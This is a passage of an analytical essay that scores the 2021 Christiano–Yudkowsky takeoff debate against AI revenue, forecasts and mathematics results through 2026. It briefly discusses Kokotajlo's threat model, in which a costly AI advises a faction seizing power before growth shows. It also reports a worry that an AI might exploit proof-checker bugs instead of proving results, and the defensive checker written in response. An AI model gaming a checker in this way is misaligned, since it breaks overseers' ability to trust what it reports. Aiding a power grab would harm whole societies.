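| 2-fold | $22.7 trillion | 7.4 years |
| 2.4-fold, the pace of autumn 2026 | $16.2 trillion | 5.5 years |
| 3-fold | $11.3 trillion | 4.1 years |
| 4.4-fold, the rise during 2026 | $6.7 trillion | 2.7 years |

These times are unreliable as forecasts because no industry has come close to this size while growing this fast. One year of such growth would also not be enough, because annual growth has to average 18.9% over four years. Leaving out other AI companies makes the times too long, while counting all revenue as new output makes them too short. Yudkowsky also pointed out that when several companies compete, their revenue may be much less than their products are worth to customers.

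Faster revenue growth can also count against Christiano's prediction. In his model of human and AI output, the prediction fails if AI output grows much more than threefold a year until it matches human output. Revenue grew faster than that in 2025 and for most of 2026. If the slower pace of the autumn continued, growth would be gradual enough to fit the prediction.

Christiano thought the biggest uncertainty was probably how much revenue AI would generate before transformative AI arrived. If revenue reached tens of trillions of dollars, he thought a gradual takeoff, by his definition, was very likely. If it reached only tens or hundreds of billions, whether the takeoff counted as gradual would depend on how one valued speculative investment in AI. Revenue was $131 billion, still in this uncertain range.

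### Is output the right thing to measure?

Christiano chose world output as his measure because faster growth is a simple consequence of very powerful AI, and he thought it would be a good guide to other large effects, including military advantages. In 2021 he also told Yudkowsky that money was the only general way he knew to tell whether people cared about an advance. Without it, he said, the two of them would keep having arguments like the one about AlphaGo, where each side could dispute how hard people had worked on earlier programs.

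Kokotajlo argued that the most important event, the point at which people lose most of their ability to prevent a disaster, might not show up in economic output because it could come years before growth speeds up. For example, a very capable AI that costs a million dollars a day to run would be far too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but it could still advise a political faction that wanted to take power. Raising output worldwide requires new products, factories and robots, while a takeover might need much less, as with Hernán Cortés's conquest of Mexico in about two years.

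His main historical example was European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled much of the Americas and controlled the oceans, but growth in world output did not really pick up until around 1850. So other societies had lost much of their power to change the outcome before it showed in world output.

One critic replied that growth in some places was already unusual by 1700. Britain's population grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, which was fast for the time, and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. Kokotajlo agreed that output in the most advanced countries was a better measure than world output, and came to think his example was weaker than he had believed, but he still thought a takeover could come first. Christiano was not convinced, because he expected AI products to take much less time to develop than earlier technologies, which would let companies use each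 system to speed up the economy before a much better one replaced it.

Kokotajlo preferred to judge a takeoff by how much warning people had, how aware they were of the risks, how many groups held power and how strange the world had become. These are closer to what matters in a disaster, but much harder to score. He also thought the share prices of AI companies were a significantly better measure than world output, though not a great one.

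Output also has a technical weakness as a measure, because an enormous improvement in some goods could have a limited effect on it. Economists adjust output for inflation by tracking the prices of many goods. Suppose the goods that make up half of people's spending become ten times cheaper and the rest stay the same price. A basket that used to cost $100 now costs $55, so the same money buys about 1.8 times as much. If the first half becomes 10,000 times cheaper instead, the basket still costs about $50, and the same money buys only about twice as much. This example is simplified, since real statistics update the basket as people change what they buy.

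Yudkowsky was confident that no four-year doubling would come before the first one-year doubling. He was willing to count an AI that consumed the solar system within days as that one-year doubling, though nobody would be left to record the result.

### Bottlenecks and regulation

Useful AI may also fail to raise output because other things limit production. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* distinguishes how fast AI's abilities improve from how fast it has an impact. Regulation and equipment shortages could slow its impact.

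His model includes a number, *ρ*, for how badly the slowest tasks limit the rest. According to Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's blog, Davidson chose a value of −0.5 based on the most similar cases in economics. He used it for research, but the same kind of equation can illustrate a whole economy:

*Y* = (*s* · *A*^*ρ* + (1 − *s*) · *H*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

Here *Y* is total output, *s* is the share of work that AI can do, *A* is the amount of that work getting done, and *H* is the amount of human work on everything else. *Y*, *A* and *H* all equal 1 at the start. If AI can do 20% of the work, doing ten times as much of that work raises output by 34%. Even an unlimited amount raises output by only 56%, because people still have to do the rest. If everyone whom AI replaced moved to the remaining work, the limit would rise to about 95%.

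In Davidson's central estimate, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. His scenario is gradual, with no jump in ability, but it might not leave time for a four-year doubling of economic output.

Yudkowsky thought the economy rejected small improvements and rewarded only those large enough to get around the rules. He gave the example of e-gold, an early digital currency that the authorities shut out. A slightly better e-gold would have been worthless, but Bitcoin escaped their control and became enormously valuable. *heretical thoughts on ai* discusses a related argument by the economist Eli Dourado, who expected bottlenecks and regulation to keep AI from raising growth much.

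One reader replied that countries can afford such rules when growth is 2% or 3%, but that a country would probably give them up if its neighbours were growing at 20% or 30%. This seems plausible, but it explains only why other countries would drop the rules once one was growing that fast. Another reader pointed out that Dourado's argument gives no reason to expect a sudden jump in AI itself. If Dourado is right, AI could improve gradually for years with little effect on output.

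Economists have seen similar delays before. In their textbook *The Economics of Growth*, Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt described how technologies such as the steam engine and the electric dynamo required expensive reorganisation, which could lower output at first. Ordinary growth in world output in 2026 is therefore compatible with AI having a large effect later.

### Verdict on the economic claim

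The formal prediction can't be scored yet, because world output has not doubled within either four years or one. Ordinary growth up to 2026 is only weak evidence for or against the prediction, because both sides allowed for such growth.

The looser forecast, that AI would earn a lot of money before it became overwhelmingly powerful, has moderate support. Revenue rose fairly smoothly from a few billion dollars to about $131 billion in three years, while AI was still far from overwhelmingly powerful. But this does little to favor Christiano's view over Yudkowsky's, because in 2021 Yudkowsky could imagine AI companions becoming a hundred-billion-dollar industry within ten years. Revenue in the trillions would be better evidence, since Yudkowsky's first reaction to that part of Christiano's forecast was that it sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. If the combined revenue of OpenAI and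 Anthropic tripled each year, it would pass $1 trillion in a little under two years.

The record gives less support to the idea that people could follow AI's progress by watching the economy. By late 2026, AI could complete some tasks that take a person a working week, but its effect on world output was barely noticeable.

Slow adoption is a reasonable and testable explanation. If it is correct, productivity should rise first in industries that adopted AI early, such as computing and publishing, and the share of companies reporting an effect on profit should start to grow. If those industries used AI heavily for several more years and their productivity grew no faster than in other industries, slow adoption would no longer explain the missing growth.

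The formal test also has deadlines, which depend on when the first one-year doubling comes. The table assumes that the IMF's forecasts for 2026 and 2027 are correct.

| Year of the first one-year doubling | World growth needed beforehand for Christiano to be right |
|---|---|
| 2029 | 81% in 2028 |
| 2030 | 37% a year in 2028 and 2029 |
| 2031 | 25% a year from 2028 to 2030 |
| 2032 | 19% a year from 2028 to 2031 |

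Slow adoption can excuse the lack of growth so far only if very powerful AI is still some years away. Kokotajlo expected slow adoption to make Christiano's prediction fail, because he thought superintelligence would arrive before weaker systems had spread widely enough to double the economy. If, before about 2031, AI begins to double world output every year, the prediction will have failed, probably because adoption was slow.

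## Dated forecasts and the claim about crowded fields

In his economic forecast, Christiano assumed that people would spend heavily on AI years before it became overwhelmingly powerful. In November 2021 he and Yudkowsky argued about whether that spending would make large jumps unlikely. They also discussed some of the few dated forecasts in their debate.

### Why crowding should prevent jumps

Christiano reasoned that giant jumps are rare where many people are already making steady progress, because somebody has usually tried the easy improvements. He also thought that valuable problems generally attract many people. Anything close to transformative AI would be extremely valuable, so he expected it to come from a crowded field. He presented these as claims about what typically happens.

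Christiano said that anything leading to transformative AI would have more work behind it than language models had in 2021. When Yudkowsky asked what would seriously challenge this view, Christiano answered "big AI applications achieved by clever insights in domains that aren't crowded". He wanted numbers for how big the applications were and how crowded the domains were. He thought surprises from outside the mainstream could still happen, but he expected them to come from less neglected areas as the stakes rose.

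Yudkowsky replied that if the last step before AGI happened in an obscure area with little funding, a huge leap there would be consistent with Christiano's own reasoning. He thought machine translation might be such an area, with perhaps 300 programmers worldwide, most of them applying existing techniques to new languages. He also pointed out that small software teams had regularly beaten big companies between 1980 and 2000. Christiano expected large coalitions to beat small ones in AI. He guessed that a year of software progress helped about as much as doubling the hardware, so even a team with better ideas would need a lot of computing power to compete.

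In September Christiano had said he would be very surprised if, within a few years, a single innovation helped as much as quadrupling the computation. He admitted that the transformer was evidence against his view. By his reading of the original paper, it had cut the computation needed about 100-fold for English-to-German translation and tenfold for English-to-French.

Reasoning training probably slightly exceeded the fourfold threshold. On the combined scale of ability, o1-mini was 0.27 points above the old trend, and a tenfold increase in computation corresponded to about 0.39 points. Its lead was therefore equivalent to using about five times as much computation (10^(0.27/0.39)). But Christiano was talking about ideas that took little work compared with the work already done on the problem. Reasoning models came from a well-funded laboratory after several groups had worked on the techniques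 for years, so they are only modest evidence against his claim.

### EfficientZero

The two men tested their views on EfficientZero almost as soon as it appeared. The program, built by a small academic team, learned to play Atari video games from very little practice. On 3 November Yudkowsky wrote that the result, if true, looked like "straight-up falsifying Paul's view". EfficientZero had used 100,000 frames of play, while DeepMind's earlier program MuZero had used 200 million. At face value, those figures allowed for an improvement of up to 2,000-fold, though MuZero seemed to have reached higher scores.

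The paper compared the two programs after the same small amount of practice. EfficientZero's average score was between two and three times the previous best. Yudkowsky objected that a ratio of scores does not show how far ahead a program is, and asked how much more practice the old method would need to catch up. Christiano agreed that this was the right measure. The writer Gwern Branwen extended a line on a graph in the paper and estimated that a more efficient version of MuZero would need about four times as much practice. One of the paper's authors told Yudkowsky that the team had not measured this.

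Christiano thought a fourfold gain was close to the trend. He guessed that MuZero had been about twice as efficient as the best method a year earlier, and that method about four times as efficient as the one before it. SPR, a program from a smaller academic group, had held the record for learning from so little practice, ahead of MuZero. It was better than MuZero at predicting what would happen next in a game. EfficientZero combined that kind of prediction with MuZero's method of searching through possible moves, and Christiano thought most specialists would have expected the combination to work.

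Christiano also said that if DeepMind had made a serious effort and failed, he would have given a new project of similar size only a 10% to 20% chance of making big progress. Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, reported that a friend at DeepMind said the company had tried the key idea before it was focusing on efficient learning, found that it did not help, and then ignored it for a while. DeepMind also published a similar method within days, so the small team was not far ahead.

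Yudkowsky had first imagined a gain of ten to 100 times, but he accepted that a fourfold gain over two years was ordinary software progress and no evidence against Christiano's view. On 26 November he told Christiano, "you win a Bayes point", meaning that events had turned out more as Christiano's view predicted. However, nobody had established the size of the gain.

He added that even a world with sudden jumps would look uneventful most of the time, so one case could not settle much. If Christiano gives each uneventful result a 90% chance and Yudkowsky gives it 80%, each such result multiplies the odds in Christiano's favour by 1.125, while a jump doubles them in Yudkowsky's favour. About six uneventful results would cancel out one jump. A fair score therefore needs many cases, chosen before their outcomes are known.

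Yudkowsky's concession did not settle his objection about neglected corners of the field. Christiano's answer depends on his forecast that no important approach will be that neglected by the time AGI is near.

### Translation and self-driving cars

Yudkowsky asked whether, in 2024, he could hire an artist who spoke no English and talk to them almost seamlessly through a machine translator. Christiano's median forecast was that a real-time translator would be about as good as an above-average bilingual person typing as fast as they could. He thought speech would probably work too, with longer delays and at greater cost.

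This was about right for widely spoken languages. Chatbots could translate written conversations well by 2024, and in May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o interpreting a live conversation between English and Italian. Christiano was less accurate about the business. He expected translation to cost about one cent a word, but Google's standard price worked out to roughly a hundredth of a cent. He also doubted that translation would be part of ordinary video calls, but Zoom and Microsoft Teams were selling translated captions by 2023. He guessed that the whole market would bring in tens of millions of dollars a year, which seems too low given that investors valued one translation company, DeepL, at $2 billion in 2024.

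He had expected Google to gain a fairly large lead through the "boring" method of training a big language model and then refining it for translation. The method worked, but other companies used it just as well. At WMT, the field's main annual contest, Anthropic's general-purpose Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the winners in nine of 11 language pairs in 2024. Yudkowsky had suspected that GPT-3 already understood enough for very good translation if someone could find a way to use that understanding, and he was largely right. But the improvement came from a heavily funded line of research, so it does not count against the claim about crowding.

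Christiano gave Tesla a one-in-three chance of having full self-driving in 2024. If Tesla did not, he gave Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, a 10% chance of operating in about half of big American cities. Tesla's system still needed a human driver's supervision at the end of 2024, and Waymo offered rides to the general public in only three metropolitan areas. Christiano had rated both outcomes unlikely and neither happened, but two forecasts are too few to show whether his probabilities were accurate.

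Waymo then expanded city by city. Compton (2026) reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* that the service had reached 14 cities by September 2026, and that the company was gradually admitting people who had signed up in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. Six weeks later, Waymo announced in *From the road* (2026) that anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa could hail a ride. Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, described another expansion at the end of October.

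Use grew too, though unevenly. California's regulator recorded 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in September, or about 357,000 a week, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). That was a record after a slow summer, but the cars carried no passenger for nearly half their miles. This resembles the "long slog" that Christiano saw in self-driving in 2021. Even the 14 cities of 2026 would be well under half of the country's 50 largest.

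### Nvidia and coding

Christiano's clearest mistake was about Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. In September 2021 he thought it was selling its processors at about ten times their cost. He said few companies had challenged it because the market had been small. He expected competitors such as Google to erode the markup as AI grew, and Nvidia's shares to do worse than those of other companies that stood to gain from AI. He was willing to use TSMC, a chip manufacturer, for the comparison.

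The opposite happened. Nvidia's gross margin rose from about 65% in the year to January 2022 to 75% in the year to January 2025, so its prices went from about 2.9 times its direct costs to four times. By the end of 2025 its share price had risen to roughly eight times its level at the time of the conversation, and TSMC's to about two and a half times. Yudkowsky had called Nvidia's lead "a pretty un-Paul-ish state of affairs" but did not make a forecast opposing Christiano's. Nvidia's success shows that one company can keep a large advantage for years in a market that many rivals badly want to enter, which weakens the idea that heavy investment quickly closes gaps. It does not show a jump in what chips could do.

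On coding, Christiano said OpenAI's Codex was not yet useful and its successors would improve fairly smoothly. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead within two and programmers adopted it everywhere. When researchers introduced the software-repair test SWE-bench in October 2023, the best model they tried solved about 2% of its problems. By the end of 2025, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset, was about 81%. The two versions are not quite comparable, but the improvement was fast and passed through many intermediate stages. That fits Christiano's forecast better, though Yudkowsky's allowed for almost any outcome.

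Yudkowsky made one firmer prediction, that the time between AI first becoming competent at a narrow task and passing the best humans would keep shrinking. For programming, Christiano suggested measuring how long AI took to go from doing the job of a $50,000-a-year engineer to doing the job of a $500,000-a-year engineer. He expected this to take years rather than decades, while Yudkowsky expected it to be "pretty darned short". There is no agreed test for either end of that range, so this prediction can't be clearly scored.

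### Were language models a crowded field?

Whether the field was crowded in 2020 depends on how broadly one defines it. Many people worked on language software, and researchers submitted more than 3,000 papers to its main conference that year. Far fewer people were training very large models. Microsoft announced one with 17 billion parameters in February 2020. The paper on GPT-3, which was ten times as large, had only 31 authors.

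Rivals soon followed, and by the end of 2021 Huawei, the South Korean company Naver, the Israeli start-up AI21 Labs, DeepMind, and Microsoft working with Nvidia had announced models with more than 100 billion parameters. So when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, several well-funded groups were already working on the same technology.

Christiano said that language modelling in 2021 was still 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the semiconductor industry. Semiconductor sales were about $556 billion that year, which would put language modelling at $56 million to $556 million.

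| Year | Spending | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Language modelling, from Christiano's comparison | $56 million to $556 million |
| 2021 | Anthropic's first funding round | $124 million |
| 2022 | OpenAI's expected costs, as reported by Fortune | About $545 million, including $89 million for staff |
| 2026 | Capital spending planned in February by Alphabet, Amazon and Meta | About $500 billion |

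The last figure includes warehouses and ordinary computing services. Even if only a tenth of it went to language models, that would be at least 90 times the top of the range for 2021. The workforce also grew, with OpenAI going from about 375 employees in January 2023 to several thousand by 2026.

ChatGPT is the best candidate for the kind of event Christiano said would challenge his view, because a fairly small company produced an enormously popular application. But it depended more on published methods than on one clever insight, and OpenAI had already spent heavily. Christiano also said he would be surprised if research produced something worth much more than it cost, although a tenfold return would not surprise him in a case picked for its success. By the end of 2023, OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $2 billion, less than four times its 2022 costs.

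GPT-3 is better evidence for Yudkowsky's view that major advances often start slightly outside the areas that get most of the money. In 2020 many people were working on language, but few were investing in models of that size. Still, OpenAI needed another two and a half years and much more money to turn GPT-3 into a product used by millions, which gave its competitors time to join in.

Alexander judged that Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson had come close on how much companies would spend and how much computing power each dollar would buy. But he thought they had badly underestimated how quickly better methods would improve efficiency, forecasting 30% a year when the actual rate was about 200%. A reader quoted his assessment under AI Futures Project's grading of *AI 2027*.

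Yudkowsky also said that once a particular AGI project cost more than $50 billion, an observer should begin to suspect that the world was a little more like Christiano's. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years. Data centres serve many models and customers, so this is not the cost of one system, but by Yudkowsky's standard it is still some evidence for Christiano's view.

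### Kokotajlo's forecast for 2026

In August 2021, Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story describing each year from 2022 to 2026. It is useful because it described gradual progress in far more detail than Christiano or Yudkowsky did. It predicted that models would grow until training one cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and that by 2023 their revenue would cover that cost within about a year. Developers would then focus less on size and more on letting models run for longer, write "notes to self" and work together in what he called bureaucracies. AI assistants would arrive by 2026.

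*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded 35 of his claims about the first three years and found 19 correct, nine partly correct or ambiguous, and seven wrong. The fully correct share fell from seven of nine for 2022 to five of ten for 2023 and seven of 16 for 2024. One of the most impressive predictions was that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. A reader pointed out that xAI's Grok-2 had used about 3 × 10²⁵. The grading took roughly an hour and relied mostly on intuition, so the totals are approximate.

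Kokotajlo's technical forecasts were generally better than his social ones. In an interview for *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), he said he had probably been wrong to expect a flood of AI propaganda and an internet split between political camps. He had also expected new chip factories to end the chip shortage in 2024, but the shortage got worse. He was right that useful agents would combine language models with reinforcement learning, but he had expected them to train on games such as Diplomacy, and developers mainly trained them on mathematics, programming and web research.

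The essay's accuracy is good evidence that someone could foresee much of the path from GPT-3 to AI assistants by extending trends and asking what developers would try next. It is weaker evidence about where AI progress eventually leads, because the story stops in 2026.

A 2025 forum discussion that included the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris produced a quick, partial score of the 2021 debate. Christiano came out "mildly" ahead because he had predicted more investment, more revenue and smoother progress in coding. Nvidia counted against him, and Yudkowsky was credited with winning their bet on the mathematics olympiad. The score was based on rereading only part of the transcripts, and Yudkowsky had avoided confident predictions in most of them.

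### Verdict on the investment claim

The investment claim has moderate support. Companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars while AI was still far from overwhelmingly powerful, and no big application up to 2026 clearly came from an insight from low-budget work in a neglected field. EfficientZero adds only a little evidence, because few people had worked on the problem and solving it had hardly any economic value.

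Support for the claim is limited because the decisive advance has not happened yet. GPT-3 shows that a crowded field can contain a promising approach that few people are pursuing, and Nvidia shows that a leader can stay ahead despite enormous rewards for catching up. The claim would be seriously weakened if a small group, working outside the main line of research, produced a system that did valuable work the large laboratories' models could not.

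## Mathematics, from the olympiad bet to open problems

Christiano and Yudkowsky made one bet for which both gave probabilities and the deadline has passed. It was about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which school students write proofs for six problems in two sessions of four and a half hours each. About the top 8% of contestants win gold medals.

### The bet

In November 2021, Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that an AI capable of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) would exist by the end of 2025. After looking up past problems and medal thresholds, Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold in any contest from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem. Christiano set out the terms of the bet in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) and treated Yudkowsky's figure as exactly 16%. Lower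 medals didn't count, though Christiano thought silver or bronze was much more likely, at perhaps 20%.

He also defined the hardest problem in advance as problem 6, with two exceptions. Problem 3 would count instead if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging things). A former medallist replied that winning gold was far easier than solving the hardest problem. The medallist reasoned that software could probably already solve most geometry problems, so an AI that could also solve the easy combinatorics problem might need only one or two more for gold.

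In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, helped by a separate geometry program, solved four of the six olympiad problems. It scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People had first translated the problems into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and the system had several days instead of the nine hours students get. It solved problem 6, which almost no student solved. But Christiano's rule counted problem 3 as the hardest that year, because problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra, and AlphaProof did not solve problem 3.

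In July 2025, experimental language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved the first five olympiad problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. Both worked in ordinary language within the contest's time limit. The olympiad's markers graded Google DeepMind's answers, while OpenAI had three former medallists grade its model's answers. Christiano confirmed he had lost the bet on gold. Neither model solved problem 6, so the event he had given a 4% chance did not happen.

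### What the bet is worth

One way to score two forecasters is to compare the probabilities they gave to what happened:

log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit for Yudkowsky if an AI won gold

log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits for Christiano if none did

One bit means that someone who had trusted both men equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much on such questions. Christiano first wrote this rule into his post, then moved it to a footnote with a warning, because neither of them had thought carefully about the olympiad. An event with an 8% chance should also happen about one time in 12. Yudkowsky would need to win four or five similar bets in a row to lead by 20 to one.

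Christiano said in advance that if AI won a gold medal, he would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to about 50%. A gold medal would suggest to him that a takeoff depended more on engineering effort and on what people chose to work on than on slow progress in machine learning. He planned to change his probabilities less if AI won gold without solving the hardest problems, which is what happened.

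He also listed limits on what the bet could test: there was almost no earlier trend to extrapolate, and few people had worked on automatic theorem proving, which had little economic value. The two men had looked for disagreements closer to the centre of the debate, but most of those would be settled too late to learn from.

The gold medals may not have shown a new ability. In *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), Epoch AI used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, who rated the five solved problems between 5 and 25 and the sixth 50. AlphaProof had already solved a problem rated 40, and Google's Deep Think had solved one rated 30 in an American contest. Since 2000, only one other olympiad had included five problems rated 25 or lower. Epoch AI thought the models had mainly become more reliable, since each had only one chance to submit its proofs and made no logical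 mistakes in five of them.

The result was still partly a surprise. Before the contest, Epoch AI gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold if Google released its results, but put the chance that at least one general language model would solve three problems at only 60%. The models that won gold were general ones, so they beat this forecast, though an unusually easy set of problems helped them.

The result is better evidence about Christiano's estimate of the date than about how AI progresses. Smooth progress that was faster than he expected would also have produced gold by 2025, and the best scores look smooth. They rose from 28 points in 2024 to 35 in 2025, and Planned Obsolescence reported that several systems scored all 42 in July 2026. In January 2026, Cotra had given AI an 80% chance of solving that year's hardest problem.

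### From small improvements to famous problems

Olympiad problems have known solutions, and until 2026 AI had added little to research mathematics. In 2025 mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, on 67 research problems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known solutions to 23 of them and matched those to 36. One of the mathematicians thought an expert could have obtained any single result in a few months.

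AI had also begun to help with the many open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. AI wrote most of the Lean code for a solution to Erdős problem 707 in October 2025, according to a timeline from Lean. The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) reports that on 21 May 2026 researchers presented an agent that had solved nine open Erdős problems and checked its work in Lean.

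A day earlier, an internal OpenAI model had disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, called this the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (The Decoder, May 2026).

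By July, a search with Anthropic's model Fable had produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture held that if a map built from polynomials changes volume by the same nonzero factor everywhere, another polynomial map can reverse it. The counterexample shows that this is false in three or more dimensions. Checking it takes only the algebra needed to calculate the volume factor and confirm that two different inputs give the same output. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it.

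The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. In June 2026, Howlett's *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations* described new results that cast doubt on AI's promise for this problem and pointed to a more human approach. On 8 September, OpenAI published a proof that blowup can occur when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, this was only the second of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, to be solved.

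People did more of the work on a rival project. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University described results he had obtained on related fluid equations with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. Tao (2026) wrote that their arguments contained significant AI input but that the two had spent weeks reworking them. The pair built on a method by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, which repeatedly adds small, rapid waves to a flow and lets its slower parts amplify them. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the approach after hearing about the unpublished work, but OpenAI denies this.

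On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof of blowup with no outside force. Tao (2026) explained in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that they had used AI heavily and followed a route experts expected, in which a computer builds an approximate solution and a proof then shows that an exact one lies nearby.

Both Navier–Stokes proofs have Lean versions, but a Lean proof does not always confirm the written one. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that OpenAI's Lean proof takes a different route from its written proof. The Lean proof establishes the theorem, but readers can't rely on it to check the written argument.

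### Hundreds of results and a refuted hypothesis

On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results at once, from about 4,000 open problems it had given its model, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). OpenAI described 63% as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Only 42% came with a complete Lean proof, and nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

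Later that month AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption on which computer scientists had based many results. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for *n* variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. The hypothesis held that the worst-case solving time grows exponentially with *n*. OpenAI released its refutation on 26 October with a Lean proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) gives another proof. An internal Claude model had found its core algorithm on 16 October with no human input.

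### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, states that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. The function carries information about how the prime numbers are distributed. In August, an unreleased version of Claude tried to prove the hypothesis and failed, but it raised the share of zeros proved to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution.

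Alpöge released a proof on 20 November. He and Claude had worked on it for weeks, after months of related work. By his account, he chose the early ideas and the analogy to follow, while Claude did much of the technical work near the end, some of it in areas he didn't know well. The written version was more than 250,000 pages long, so he published only the Lean code, which is about 17 million lines.

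The checking took about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four steps:

1. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof.
3. Two independent programs confirmed that the code proved exactly Mathlib's statement.
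4. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted every step.

The choice of checkers mattered because AI had recently become good at finding bugs in them. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes a short spike of such discoveries in 2026 and worries that an AI might exploit a bug instead of finding a real proof. Breitner had therefore written a checker with a proof that it can't accept a false result. One of the other checkers checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026).

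Understanding the proof will take much longer. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide, written with several AI models, that still relies on 13 statements it does not prove.

### Looking for an earlier trend

The number of famous problems solved by AI went from zero to one in May 2026. A first step from zero does not count as a discontinuity, so applying the procedure requires another measure with a longer history.

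On FrontierMath, a logistic curve through the best scores of late 2024 (2%) and late 2025 (40.7%) reaches about 95% at the end of 2026, close to the 98% that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra on the hardest tier. The tiers are not directly comparable, and two points are too few to establish a trend, but the scores show no clear jump in 2026, though they are too close to 100% to show a large one.

Lists of open problems have no ceiling of this kind, but the success rate depends on who chooses the problems. OpenAI's model solved about 9% of those it attempted for the October release, while Leech and colleagues put the rate in an earlier OpenAI announcement at 45%. The counts of nine solved Erdős problems in May and 234 full solutions in October come from different companies, different lists and probably very different amounts of computation, so the apparent doubling every month is not a reliable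 measure of progress.

Proof length is a worse measure. A week before Alpöge's announcement, theHigherGeometer (2026) pointed to a Lean library that confirms the Riemann hypothesis only for zeros up to a height of 100 million. The library has 240 million lines, 14 times as many as the proof of the full hypothesis, though nobody had doubted the result. The Jacobian counterexample, by contrast, is short.

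Two records in mathematics itself have long histories. The first is the share of the Riemann zeta function's nontrivial zeros proven to lie on the critical line. The second is the factor by which each extra variable multiplies the worst-case running time of the best 3-SAT algorithm. A lower factor is better, and a factor of 1 would mean no exponential growth.

| Record | Earlier progress | AI result in 2026 | Jump at the long-run rate | Jump at the more recent rate |
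|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of zeta zeros proved to lie on the line | 34.2% in 1974, 40.9% in 1989, 41.6% in 2018 | 67.2% | About 145 years | About 1,000 years |
| Growth factor for 3-SAT | 1.618 in 1985, 1.333 in 1999, 1.307 in 2019 | As close to 1 as one likes | About 27 years | About 225 years |

These sizes come from straight-line trends, minus the years since the last record. The "more recent" rates start from 1989 and 1999. Both jumps pass the ten-year threshold on either trend, and the jump in zeta zeros also passes the 100-year threshold. Specialists had worked on both records for decades, so neither was neglected in the ordinary sense, though there were few specialists and little money in either problem.

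Records like these also jump without AI. In 1942 Atle Selberg proved that a positive share of the zeros lies on the line, but the share his method gave was tiny. In 1974 Norman Levinson raised the proven share above a third in one step. A new method in mathematics often brings a large gain followed by decades of small refinements, so a trend fitted to the refinements makes the gain from the next new method look enormous.

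### A threshold or a jump?

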